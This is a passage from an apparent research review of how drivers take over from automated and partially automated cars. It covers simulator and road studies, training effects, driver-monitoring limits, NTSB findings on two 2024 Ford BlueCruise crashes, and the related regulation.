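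Their takeovers did not get worse as they looked at the road less, or better with practice. On average, drivers looked at the road within a second of the request and took control after three to four seconds, with a slight, unexplained slowdown in the second session. But 15 seconds is a generous amount of time to take over and the situations were easy, so any harm from looking away would have been hard to detect. The quick first look at the road also often did not last. In Gothenburg, drivers looked at the dashboard at least twice in the six seconds after three-quarters of the requests.

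Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) compared Level 3, where the car may need the driver to take over, with Level 4, where it can cope without the driver, among 61 people over six sessions. Attention changed in much the same way at both levels, and only the responses to takeover requests developed differently. Knowing they might have to take over apparently did little to keep the Level 3 drivers watching the road. The Level 3 group probably includes the people from the 2020 paper, so the two results are not independent.

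Both papers belong to L3Pilot, a European project that tested Level 3 and Level 4 cars. *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences*, the project's final report on repeated use, adds a Wizard-of-Oz study and a study on real roads to the simulator work. In it, Metz, Wörle and colleagues conclude that people get used to the automation and come to trust it over several drives. The added studies make it less likely that the growth in trust is an artefact of the simulator, though trust is not a measure of where drivers look.

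In *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, Wörle and Metz report that half the participants in a simulator study of repeated Level 3 use fell asleep at some point, and that sleep impaired their takeovers. The share of time drivers spend looking at the road cannot distinguish sleeping from reading a magazine, because their eyes are off the road in both cases.

### When drivers are supposed to watch

Drivers using partial automation must keep watching the road, but many become less attentive over time. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, and MIT's AgeLab lent 10 people a Volvo S90 for a month. The car's Pilot Assist system steers and controls the speed. By the end of the month, drivers using it were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. These figures,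 from IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), replaced earlier ones after the researchers found errors in their video coding.

The newest field result is more mixed. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, followed 29 people who drove the same model for four weeks. Two groups of 10 were more likely to be doing something else, or to have both hands off the wheel, in the second fortnight than in the first. A third group, of nine, did these things often from the start. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports that this group was distracted more than 30% of the time with Pilot Assist on. These nine people did a lot of motorway driving and had newer software, and the study cannot separate the effects of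 the two. Seeing the car drive well on motorways would explain their early confidence, but so would being a different kind of driver.

Both studies counted visible activities such as eating or handling a phone, which only roughly indicate where someone is looking. The drivers were volunteers in borrowed cars rather than their own. *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, June 2025) announced an analysis of more than 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months, which is long enough to show whether attention levels off or keeps falling.

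Reminders change drivers' behaviour, though not always as intended. In the second study that IIHS describes, 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. At that time, the car checked attention only by sensing force on the steering wheel, and about half the warnings went to drivers who had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough.

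From the first week to the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalated warnings became 64% less frequent. Drivers had learned to respond before the warnings escalated. Around the reminders, however, they looked away more, had both hands off the wheel more and did other things more than before. The MIT researcher Pnina Gershon calls such habits "check behaviors", which the MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics defines as brief glances that may satisfy the car's monitoring without fully restoring attention. A quick response to a reminder is therefore a poor sign of attention once a driver has had weeks to learn the timing.

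VDA, the German car industry's association, published a comparison in which drivers paid similar or better attention to the road with hands-free partial automation than with systems that require a hand on the wheel. VDA credits cameras that check the driver's gaze with keeping drivers involved enough to compensate for the physical disadvantage of having their hands off the wheel.

But a driver can avoid warnings from such a camera and still respond badly. In a Munich simulator, 22 people used partial automation in city traffic on five days. The car warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in any thirty. They spent about 20% of the time looking away throughout, though their individual glances seemed to get longer over the first four drives. On the fifth day, the car failed for the first time and drove towards a construction barrier without a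 warning. An attentive driver had almost six seconds to react from the first sign of trouble. Two people hit the barrier, and several others came within 1.5 seconds of hitting it.

### Predicting who will crash

Tivesten and colleagues used data from 54 participants in the Volvo experiments with partial automation to try to predict which drivers would crash, based on their behaviour before the obstacle appeared. They found three patterns linked to crashing: little attention to the road, unusually concentrated gaze, and slow responses to attention reminders. An algorithm that combined these patterns classified the drivers very well.

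A patent application, *System and Method for Detecting and/or Preventing Automation Expectation Mismatch in Vehicle* (2020), appears to describe the same algorithm and gives example thresholds. Its accuracy and detection rates are consistent with a group of 54 drivers, 21 of whom crashed. The number of drivers showing each pattern can be calculated from those rates.

| Pattern | Example threshold | Among 21 who crashed | Among 33 who did not |
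|---|---|---|---|
| Little attention | Eyes on the road for under 1.2 of the last 4 seconds, more than 3% of the time | 12 | 3 |
| Slow response | Average response to reminders over 0.9 s | 7 | 0 |
| Concentrated gaze | Eyes on the road for over 55 of the last 60 seconds, more than 38% of the time | 5 | 1 |
| At least one of these | | 20 | 4 |

For the two gaze patterns, a driver had to exceed the limit over both the last 6 minutes and the last 30 minutes. Three per cent of 30 minutes is 54 seconds, so the drivers who paid little attention did not have to look away for long in total.

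Drivers seem to have ended up in the same kind of crash in different ways. Little attention was the most common pattern, but it identified only 57% of the drivers who crashed. The 20 drivers the algorithm identified showed 24 instances of these patterns in total, so at least 16 of them showed just one.

Looking away is risky because the driver can miss the first sign of a hazard. Frequent glances away may also be a symptom of an underlying problem, which is that the driver already trusts the car to manage.

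Looking at the road too much can be a bad sign, because someone who is driving normally also checks the mirrors, the speed and the surroundings. In Gothenburg, people driving manually looked at the road about 75% of the time, below the 92% that the patent application uses as its limit for a whole minute. A driver who hardly moves their eyes may be daydreaming, or may be watching the back of the car in front without thinking about what lies beyond it. A camera would record full attention in both cases. Victor and colleagues argue that a key part of engagement is understanding that one has to act, which neither gaze nor a hand on the wheel can establish.

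These results probably overstate how well the algorithm works. It seems to have been tested on the same 54 drivers whose patterns were used to build it, and thresholds chosen to fit one group usually do less well on another. The group also contained a larger share of drivers who were about to crash than most real groups would. If 50 of 1,000 drivers would crash when the automation failed, and the algorithm worked as well as it did here, it would catch about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 115 of the other 950, so seven in ten of the drivers it flagged would have coped. False alarms might be tolerable if the car only gave a reminder, but less so if it switched the automation off. The patent application suggests a subtler response, in which the car wanders a little more within its lane so that the driver trusts it less.

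### Watching without acting

Louw and colleagues examined the last few seconds before a crash. Their 75 drivers used partial automation in a moving simulator for about 20 minutes. Six times, a flashing symbol signalled that the automation was uncertain and that they should decide whether to intervene. Twice, the car ahead braked hard about three seconds after the signal.

Nineteen drivers crashed the first time the car ahead braked, and four crashed the second time. Even if none of the four had crashed the first time, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in 1,000. Between the two events, the drivers had experienced three harmless events of the same kind, so they had practised checking the road as well as braking.

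Before the first emergency, the drivers who crashed were late to look at the centre of the road. In the first two seconds after the symbol appeared, 51% of their looks fell there, compared with 70.5% in the first second and 84% in the second for drivers who avoided a crash. In the third second, the share rose to 97% for the drivers who were about to crash and was near 71% for the others. Louw and colleagues suggest that the event may have overwhelmed the drivers who crashed, or that they trusted the car to deal with it.

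Seeing the road beforehand didn't clearly help. The simulator hid the road in fog for some groups until the symbol appeared. Five of the 15 drivers who had seen the road throughout and had no other task crashed, compared with two of the 15 who had seen only thick fog and quiz questions. Such small groups can differ by chance, and the differences among the five groups were not significant.

In *Takeover performance according to the level of disengagement during automated driving*, Gallouin, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared watching the road directly with three other states in a French simulator experiment. Each of the 40 participants faced 16 different emergencies at 90 km/h, four in each state, with an average time budget of 4.2 seconds.

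| What the driver was doing | Takeover request | Collisions in about 160 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | No | 48 |
| Watching the road | Yes | 24 |
| Playing a word game on a tablet | Yes | 27 |
| Lying back with eyes closed | Yes | 40 |

Among drivers who were watching the road, a takeover request halved the number of collisions. With a request, drivers playing a game did almost as well as those watching, even though the game left them no time to look at the road. Drivers who lay back with their eyes closed did clearly worse. They took over in 1.41 seconds on average, compared with 1.01 seconds for drivers who were watching and got a request, and the extra 0.4 seconds mattered because there was so little time. They also had to reach farther for the wheel.

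There were 40 collisions when drivers had their eyes closed and an alarm, and 48 when they were told to watch and had no alarm. That difference is too small to show that the first condition was safer. Gallouin and colleagues had not yet analysed where people looked, so some of the 48 collisions may have involved drivers who had looked away. The emergencies came every two to four minutes, which gave these drivers good reason to stay alert.

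## Can explanation or practice prepare drivers for the first takeover?

Practising takeovers beforehand improves a driver's first real one, at least when the car gives a warning. The advantage shrinks quickly, because unprepared drivers learn much the same from their first few takeovers. Explanation alone can change how much drivers trust the car and whether they keep their hands on the wheel, but it has not clearly made them respond sooner to a failure that comes without a warning.

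### Preparation before the first drive

In one simulator experiment with conditional automation, drivers received no preparation, a description of takeover requests, practice with them, or both, and then took over twice. Preparation helped more in the first takeover than in the second, possibly because the unprepared drivers had learned from the first.

The unprepared drivers also trusted the automation most, both before and after using it. Trust rose in every group after people used the system. Preparation therefore seems to teach people how to take over and also make them a little more sceptical of the car. The experiment cannot show how much each effect contributed to the better first takeover.

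Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, looked more closely at what kind of preparation works. They divided 84 people with little or no knowledge of automated cars into four groups of 21. One group had no preparation. The other three learned about the car's sensors, its limits and the effects of distraction, and then about seven example situations, three of which were urgent takeovers. They did so in different ways:

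- on a monitor, by reading and watching videos
- in a virtual-reality headset, driving with a hand-held game controller
- in the same headset, driving with a steering wheel and pedals

Everyone then drove a simulator in which a voice gave ten seconds' notice of a takeover. All three kinds of preparation improved performance at the first measurement, but only practice with a wheel and pedals improved the quality of the takeover. The two headset groups had the same materials and graphics, so the difference between them probably comes from the controls. A driver who has steered around an obstacle only with a thumbstick knows what to do but has not practised it with a wheel and pedals.

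After three takeover requests, the other groups had caught up with the group that had practised with a steering wheel. Half an hour of practice therefore taught drivers about as much as three takeovers in the simulated car. On a road, one of those first three takeovers might be an emergency, so the early advantage could still matter a great deal.

The two experiments had conflicting results on trust. Ebnali and colleagues report that their tours increased it, whereas in the earlier experiment the drivers with no preparation were the most trusting. The content of the preparation may explain the difference, since a tour that shows an automated car handling many situations could raise trust, while a lesson devoted to takeover requests could lower it.

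Previous experience also seems to help outside a training programme. Ansar and Farooq (2024), in *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, analysed 304 takeovers by 104 people. Those who were familiar with automated vehicles and had handed control back and forth before were less likely to take over unsafely, which in this study meant reacting slowly. Familiarity made takeovers feel less mentally demanding only when drivers chose to take over themselves, not when the vehicle requested it. The researchers did not assign experience at random, so the experienced drivers may also have differed from the others in age, interest or skill.

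### What a practice run hides

Many researchers have participants practise takeovers before measuring them. If practice improves the first takeover, these researchers will underestimate the problem. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, participants had already used the same simulator in other experiments, and they had a five-minute practice run that included the takeover process before the 18 test scenarios. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, a Newcastle University study, participants practised breaking off a read-aloud task and moving back into a driving position.

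Without a rehearsal, the researchers might measure how long people take to find an unfamiliar button. But rehearsing narrows the gap between the first and second measured takeovers, so the pooled gain of about one second probably understates how much a completely unprepared driver would improve.

Rehearsals also make experiments hard to compare. If drivers rehearse takeovers in one laboratory but not in another, the same warning sound will seem to work better in the first.

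In *Take-over expectation and criticality in Level 3 automated driving*, Lotz, Russwinkel and Wohlfarth (2020) recruited 27 professional truck drivers and analysed 20 of them. The participants drove an automated Mercedes truck at 90 km/h on a German test track while doing a geography quiz on a tablet. They first completed a guided tutorial that included seven takeovers. They reacted significantly faster in the test that followed than in the tutorial, and by then the first takeover of each kind was no longer measurably slower than the rest, so an analysis of the test phase alone would have found no first-takeover effect.

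*PADA-AD Test*, a proposal for a standard takeover test, instead uses a 5-to-10-minute manual familiarisation drive and gives drivers only general information about the study beforehand. Drivers can get used to the simulator's steering and brakes without practising the takeover that the test is meant to measure.

### What drivers learn over several takeovers

Drivers may learn to respond quickly after one or two takeovers, but they seem to take longer to learn to steer well afterwards. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers’ Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues asked 49 people to drive the same simulated commute on five consecutive days. For about 20 minutes of each trip, the car drove itself along a dual carriageway while they used their phones, read or worked on a laptop. Sixty seconds before automated driving ended, the car alerted them to get ready, and 10 seconds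 before it ended, the car alerted them to resume control.

On the first day, the average driver drifted more than two metres to the left within three seconds of taking over, which put the car in the next lane. Ten seconds after the takeover, drivers were typically still outside their lane. On the second and third days, they needed about eight seconds to get back into it. On the last two days, they stayed in their lane but were still 0.5 to 0.8 metres from its centre. Large and colleagues doubt that drivers were changing lanes on purpose, because the drivers later tried to return to the middle of the original lane.

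Some of this improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator. Participants drove manually for about ten minutes a day, but the researchers analysed only the ten seconds after each takeover, so those seconds can't be compared with the same person's ordinary steering. Steering was also steadiest on the fourth day, when bad weather forced an emergency takeover with an urgent alarm and no 60-second notice. Large and colleagues suspect the alarm made people concentrate harder.

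Over the five days, drivers got better at taking over, but they also watched the road less. They spent about a third of the automated period watching it on the first day and less than a fifth on the last, so they were less likely to know what was happening on the road when they had to take over. Their trust in the car rose over the week, and the emergency did not reduce it.

In a small test-track study, *First encounter effects in testing of highly automated vehicles*, Andersson, Habibovic and Rizgary (2021) found the same change in attention even though drivers had no takeover to practise. Eight drivers attended two sessions a week apart in a car that needed no supervision. At the second session, they relaxed sooner and spent more time looking away from the road. Experience with a reliable car teaches people to expect it to cope, which prepares them poorly for a situation it can't handle.

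The design of the takeover request may affect how much drivers learn. In an experiment by Roche and colleagues (2019) with three takeovers, drivers' behaviour improved when the request was only a sound, and drivers doing a visual task looked at the road less.

Drivers seem to do most of their learning early. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on adaptive cruise control, followed 15 newcomers who read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times within two months. Their learning followed a power law, steep at first and then flattening, and most of it came in their first use of the system. But adaptive cruise control leaves the steering to the driver, so these participants were still driving while they learned to use the system.

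The newest study of practice is also the furthest from real driving. In *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026) showed 45 people videos of a car on an empty four-lane road. When signalled to take over, participants pressed one of two buttons to change lane or speed. Half the signals indicated which change they would need to make. In half the trials, participants first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word, which stood in for a distraction such as a phone call.

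People responded in 585 milliseconds after an informative signal and 628 after an uninformative one. This advantage was largest at the start, when people had the least practice, and shrank over the 240 trials. The benefit of preparation also shrank with practice in the simulator.

The distraction cut the benefit of an informative signal from 50 to 37 milliseconds. Berger and colleagues had expected this interference to be strongest at the beginning, but it appeared only after some practice and then disappeared. They suggest that it arose while participants were learning to handle the two tasks as a sequence, a process that may not occur on a road. Participants had practised every task beforehand and knew that a signal would come in every trial. The study therefore provides little evidence about a true first takeover, although Berger and colleagues recommend research into whether drivers could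 practise takeovers in a safe environment.

### When being told changes little

Most of the encouraging results come from takeovers that the car requested. Results are worse when the car gives no warning. In the Volvo experiments, 16 of 60 drivers crashed even though most had attended a class about the car's inability to detect obstacles.

In *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021) tested whether drivers' expectations affect how they respond to a surprise. Their 96 participants drove a partially automated car in Virginia. Half were taught that the steering system would keep the car centred and rarely need help. The others were taught that it made slight corrections and that they would probably have to intervene. The steering was actually good for half of each group and poor for the other half, so the training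 was wrong for half the participants.

After 45 minutes on public roads, participants drove along a test track at 40 mph, sometimes while texting or watching a video. On the seventh of 12 runs, without a warning, either a safety driver in the back used a hidden steering wheel to steer the car over the right-hand lane marking, or the car in front swerved to reveal another that had slowed to 20 mph.

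Just before the surprise, the odds of having both hands off the wheel most of the time were about three times as high among drivers who had heard in training that the steering was good. But training had no significant effect on how long drivers took to resolve the event. Thirteen drivers, about one in seven, had not reacted after six seconds, when the experimenter stepped in.

This is weaker evidence against training than it appears. The test statistic of 2.8 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.09, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The versions of the training also differed only in how they described the steering. Half the drivers then met a slow car ahead, a situation that involved the adaptive cruise control, which the training had described the same way to everyone. There was little reason to expect a lesson about lane keeping to make anyone brake sooner.

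The resolution time is also a rough measure, because the cruise control could slow the test car by itself when the slow car appeared. Several drivers watched the road without braking because they wanted to "see what the car would do". Waiting worked in this event, but it is dangerous when the car has not detected the obstacle.

Russell and colleagues describe a simulator study by Beggiato and Krems (2013), who gave drivers a correct, an idealised or an overly pessimistic account of adaptive cruise control. Drivers' beliefs about the system became more accurate with use, but the initial account continued to influence how much they trusted and accepted it. Drivers also needed more mental effort to correct a false impression than to start with an accurate one.

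Knowing when a takeover will come should be even more useful than knowing that one might. In the truck study, drivers knew that a yellow warning with a ten-second countdown would always appear at the end of a straight, before a steep curve that the automation could not handle. A red warning could appear anywhere and meant they should take over at once. Sometimes the truck also jerked to the right as the red warning appeared. The table covers test-phase takeovers that began with the driver's hands off the wheel.

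| | Takeovers | Eyes on road | Hands on wheel | First steering or pedal input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, expected | 67 | 0.32 s | 0.71 s | 1.22 s |
| Red, unexpected | 53 | 0.50 s | 0.77 s | 1.11 s |
| Red with a jerk | 42 | 0.26 s | 0.71 s | 0.84 s |

Drivers prepared for the predictable takeovers. They were already looking at the road in about half of them, but in only one of the unexpected takeovers, and the warning type significantly affected when they touched the wheel. But expecting the warning did not significantly change the timing of their first steering or pedal input, which came slightly later on average.

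However, the two warnings also differed in urgency. The yellow one gave drivers ten seconds, and the red one told them to act immediately. A driver who sees a curve coming and has ten seconds has no reason to hurry, which could have cancelled out any advantage from being prepared. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues pooled, predictable requests led to takeovers about half a second faster. Lotz and colleagues also suggest that their threshold for a steering input may have been too high to register a gentle response.

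Advice at the moment of the takeover may be more useful than advice given beforehand. In the Nottingham study, some drivers were told to check for hazards and then to resume control. During the emergency on day four, 36% of them checked their side mirrors. Of the drivers who were told only to resume control, about 4% checked the left mirror and none checked the right. The extra checks did not clearly improve their driving, though traffic was sparse and nobody had to change lane.

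Another group had a display that showed throughout the drive whether the car's sensors were working. In the emergency, they were ready to drive 2.1 seconds sooner than drivers without it. The display turned red at that moment, so it may have helped by acting as an extra alarm rather than by keeping them better informed during the drive.

### A different failure, months later

Drivers can't rehearse every possible failure, so preparation has to carry over to events they have not practised. Some parts of a takeover are the same each time, such as recognising the request, putting down a phone and switching the automation off. Others depend on the event, so practice responding to a broken-down car may not help someone recognise that the steering is drifting.

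The truck drivers had practised only takeovers in which the truck stayed on course. When it first jerked to the right, they responded in 0.81 seconds, compared with 0.73 on later occasions, a difference that was not significant. Their training may have carried over, but Lotz and colleagues note that the sudden sideways movement could have triggered an instinctive response. A loud warning also sounded as the truck jerked. Neither cue would help a driver whose car continues smoothly towards an obstacle.

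Other results are less encouraging. Drivers in Radlmayr's experiment did not get faster over three different situations, and some Volvo drivers crashed 15 minutes after the car had drifted out of its lane. Brandenburg and Roche (2020) studied drivers' ability to transfer knowledge between takeovers.

Preparation also has to last until the driver needs it. The Nottingham drivers improved even though they took over only once a day, so they must have retained some of what they learned overnight and through another 20 minutes of automated driving. But the routine takeovers always came at the end of the same stretch of road, and the longest gap between takeovers was a day.

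A surprise can make drivers more careful for a while. After the event on the Virginia track, drivers were less likely to have their hands off the wheel, and those watching a video looked away from the road about eight percentage points less, even though the researchers had told them no more surprises were planned. The drivers made only five more runs, too few to tell how long the caution would have lasted.

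Any benefit of experiencing a failure may fade as trust recovers. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) found that takeovers and malfunctions reduced drivers' trust in the automation, but that trust recovered as the car kept driving without errors. Trust did not dip among drivers who had received clear information in advance. If the dip makes people watch more closely, explaining failures beforehand could remove that benefit. The absence of a dip could also be harmless, because people who understand a failure might have less need to lose trust in the whole system.

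None of these experiments tested whether practice still helps after months of faultless automated driving. The closest was by Bourrelly and colleagues, whose drivers had taken over once before their hour of films and still did worse after the hour than after ten minutes. The earlier takeover may still have helped, but the experiment had no comparison group that went through the hour without one. Researchers could test this by training half of a group of new owners, waiting until each had driven for several months without a failure, and then staging the same unwarned event for everyone. Testing a few trained drivers in the first week as well would show how much of the benefit had been lost.

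## What do the findings mean for cars that need a supervising driver?

Partial automation relies on drivers to notice a failure without a warning and act at once, which is what they do worst in these experiments. Rules and products mostly address this by checking that the driver's eyes are on the road or hands are on the wheel. These checks catch some inattentive drivers, but no remedy tested so far has reliably prevented late or missing responses to a first unwarned failure. Supervised cars could still be safer than ordinary ones if the automation fails rarely enough.

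### Do the experiments carry over to the road?

De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), who have done takeover research themselves, argue in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?* that most of it has little in common with driving a real automated car. They cite a pooled analysis by Zhang and colleagues, including de Winter, in which 96% of the studies used a simulator and 93% of the takeover times were measured after a takeover request.

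Participants also spent little time in the simulated car. Across 91 experiments, the median driving time was 36 minutes, including practice. That gave participants little time to become drowsy and no chance to develop the trust that comes from months of owning a car. De Winter and colleagues cite Farber's 1999 objection that nobody had grounds to assume simulator participants were as alert, or as sleepy, as real drivers would be.

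Takeovers also begin differently in real test cars than in most experiments. In an analysis of 159,840 disengagements of the automation, trained safety drivers initiated three-quarters, mostly before the car had recognised a problem. Most participants in experiments respond to an alarm.

At 120 km/h, a car would have to detect an obstacle 233 metres ahead to give the driver the usual time budget of 7 seconds. De Winter and colleagues doubt that sensors can do this reliably, and add that a car able to do so could brake or steer around the obstacle itself. Braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car in about 70 metres, less than a third of the distance available, so it makes little sense to hand a dangerous situation to someone watching a film.

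The argument works best for obstacles that appear suddenly. A car's map may show roadworks or a motorway exit ahead that the car can't handle, and de Winter and colleagues accept that takeovers will happen there. But the car could give 20 seconds' notice or more, so there is no particular reason to test people with only seven seconds.

De Winter and co-authors also print and answer objections from reviewers and colleagues. One objection was that some experiments used lower speeds, at which sensors need less range. They reply that most scenarios take place on motorways, many of them at 130 km/h. Another was that takeover requests will become more common as cars improve. They reply that drivers can rely on these requests only if the car never fails to issue one when needed, and that a car this good might as well do all the driving.

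The debate about tiredness is less one-sided. A few studies kept people driving for one and a half to three hours, and de Winter and colleagues concede that these drivers got tired but still took over quickly. They point out that participants get faster during a session as they learn what to expect, which could hide the effect of fatigue. They may be right, but their suggestion that published takeover times are too optimistic for tired drivers still has little direct support.

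De Winter and colleagues also claim that older research on braking could have supplied many of the findings. Only 5 of the 119 publications in the pooled analysis cite Green's 2000 review, although it covers expectation, urgency and age. Their criticism is fair for reaction times but less fair for the Volvo test-track experiments, because a driver in an ordinary car can't wait for the car to act.

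The critique most weakens studies of warned takeovers with short time budgets, and least affects the smaller body of work on silent failures, which de Winter and colleagues want researchers to expand. Tests on real roads also show the same effect of repetition as simulator studies. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite two road tests in which drivers took over faster as they completed more rides.

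### Two fatal crashes in 2024

Crash investigations can show how people behave in cars they have driven for months. The newest detailed example is *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), by the US National Transportation Safety Board. It covers two crashes in which a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, a hands-free form of partial automation, hit stationary cars on a motorway at night.

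| | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 72 mph (limit 45) | 75 mph (limit 70) |
| Deaths | 2 | 1 |
| Driver's condition | Impaired by alcohol | No sign of intoxication |
| Driver's attention | Probably on a phone | On the navigation screen |
| Braking or steering before impact | None | None |

Automation was only one of several causes of the Philadelphia crash. The driver had also been drinking and was going 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB also found that the car's driver-facing camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in the same line of sight, so the driver could have held up a phone without triggering an alert.

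The San Antonio crash is more informative. The driver had bought the car new, and it had covered nearly 12,000 miles. The road was straight and lit, and the stopped Honda was in clear view for the last 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at his speed. The Volvo drivers had 2.5 seconds once their obstacle was fully visible.

In the last five seconds, the driver, who had been following directions to a charging station, kept looking at the central screen for 1 to 1.6 seconds at a time. He looked ahead three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The monitoring system still classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. It counted a driver as distracted only after five unbroken seconds of looking away, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

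He may also not have known that, above 65 mph, the car's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow down for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design to avoid sudden braking for bridges and road signs. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it does not mention this rule. Although this is a system limitation, a driver who had read the manual would have been as unprepared for it as for a malfunction.

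Ford's design also complicates the argument that a car able to detect an obstacle could deal with it. The car may detect a stationary object and still not brake, because its sensors cannot identify the object with enough confidence. A false alarm would be less dangerous than braking hard on a motorway for no reason, so asking the driver for help may sometimes make sense, although drivers would learn to ignore the requests if there were too many.

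The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. The gaze data clearly show the distraction, but the overreliance is partly an inference, since people also crash while looking at navigation screens in ordinary cars.

A long, unbroken spell of automation probably doesn't explain the crash. The car had been running for only 26 minutes, and ten minutes of data from the trip show several switches between manual driving, cruise control and BlueCruise. Twice in those ten minutes, the car prompted the driver to hold the wheel, and he did so within about two seconds. The recording ended five and a half minutes before the crash. A driver can apparently respond quickly to routine prompts and still miss a stopped car a few minutes later.

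Neither crash shows how a sober, attentive driver would have coped. In both, the driver of a car just ahead swerved around the stationary vehicles, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers. Earlier crashes with Tesla's Autopilot began similarly, as de Winter and colleagues note, because the automation missed the hazard and so issued no takeover request.

### What the rules expect of the driver

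UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, a form of conditional automation, and applies in more than 50 countries and other contracting parties. According to Bazilinskyy and colleagues, drivers may stop watching the road on certain roads that have no cross traffic and a barrier between the two directions. They must still be able to respond to a takeover request. The regulation originally limited the system to 60 km/h. Since a 2022 amendment, cars may use it at up to 130 km/h if they can change lanes while bringing themselves to a safe stop.

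The experiments support this division of work when the takeover request comes early, since nearly all warned drivers respond. Early requests are harder to give at higher speeds. To give ten seconds' notice of an obstacle, the car must detect it 167 metres ahead at 60 km/h and 361 metres ahead at 130 km/h.

Some drivers may keep watching the road even when they are allowed to look away, at least at first. Bazilinskyy and colleagues put eight Dutch driving assessors, who train driving examiners, in the back of a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle in real traffic jams and told them they did not have to watch the road while the system was on. The assessors generally kept watching anyway and saw it as their job to anticipate trouble. But they were professionals, they knew a person was driving, and they had to describe their thoughts aloud throughout, which probably kept them alert. In the longer simulator study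 by Metz and colleagues, ordinary drivers looked at the road less and less over the first few sessions.

Partial automation falls under UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, which leaves the driver responsible throughout. Supervision works only if drivers who are watching the road also act in time, and many of the Volvo drivers watched the road but did not act in time. Supervised systems will probably remain more common than Level 3 systems for now. Some carmakers have paused their Level 3 systems, citing weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions the systems can handle, though some plan to bring them back or move straight to cars that need no fallback driver.

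The United States has no federal performance standard for monitoring drivers who use partial automation. The NTSB has asked NHTSA to require systems that minimise driver disengagement and misuse, and wants the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines for carmakers. According to ArcaMax, NHTSA, which can enforce rules, was still investigating the two Ford crashes after the NTSB announced its findings.

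According to ArcaMax, Ford says neither automatic braking nor speed assistance was a factor in the crashes. But the NTSB lists the braking system's failure to detect the stopped car as a contributing cause of the San Antonio crash, and the poor integration of speed assistance with BlueCruise as a contributing cause of the Philadelphia crash. From version 1.4, BlueCruise works only if automatic braking is on. This fixes one of the problems the NTSB criticised, but it would not have helped in San Antonio, where automatic braking was already on.

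Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which requires constant supervision despite its name, is harder to supervise because it also handles junctions. Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) reports that NHTSA began investigating 2.88 million Teslas with the system in October 2025. The agency was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries.

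A supervising driver has little time to intervene in such a case, as a rough calculation shows. To stop comfortably for a red light from 40 mph, braking at 3 m/s², a car has to start braking about 53 metres away. A driver who brakes hard, at 8 m/s², can wait until about 20 metres away. The car covers the distance between those points in less than two seconds, and a surprised driver needs about a second and a half to start braking. A driver who first waits even half a second to see whether the car will stop will therefore brake too late to stop at the light.

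Two events in 2026 added to the pressure on NHTSA. In June it opened a special investigation after a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman inside, as ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) reports. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using an automated driving system, according to TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026), but his statement alone cannot establish what the car was doing. In September a House Democrat urged the agency to act on drivers who misuse Tesla's systems, including by sleeping, as Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports.

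Advertising and system names can undermine the instruction to supervise. At the hearing on the Ford crashes, the NTSB's chair showed a commercial in which a mother in the driver's seat closes her eyes and pretends to conduct a symphony, according to Fortune (2026). *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (Nordhoff, 2024) cites a survey by Teoh that compared the names of five partially automated systems. People were most likely to think it safe to take their hands off the wheel or do something else when the system was called "Autopilot".

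### Watching the driver with a camera

Ford's monitoring would never have alerted a driver who looked ahead for 0.2 seconds in every five, even though that driver would have been watching the road only 4% of the time. The NTSB has asked Ford to count short glances away over a longer period, to recognise when a driver is looking at a phone held in their line of sight to the road, and to issue alerts sooner. It also points out that the European New Car Assessment Programme and IIHS already use stricter tests.

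A limit on accumulated glances would probably have caught the San Antonio driver, if his last five seconds were typical of the minutes before. But such a limit may not be enough to prepare drivers for a first failure. The car in the five-day Munich experiment had one, and two of the 22 drivers still hit the construction barrier.

Cameras also miss drivers who watch the road but do nothing, as some did in the Volvo experiments, where requiring a hand on the wheel did not help. A good camera can help with distraction from phones and navigation screens, but it can't make the driver stop waiting for the car to act.

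### Time budgets that fit the driver

Where the car can give a warning, it could give slower drivers more time. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the driver will need and then add a buffer:

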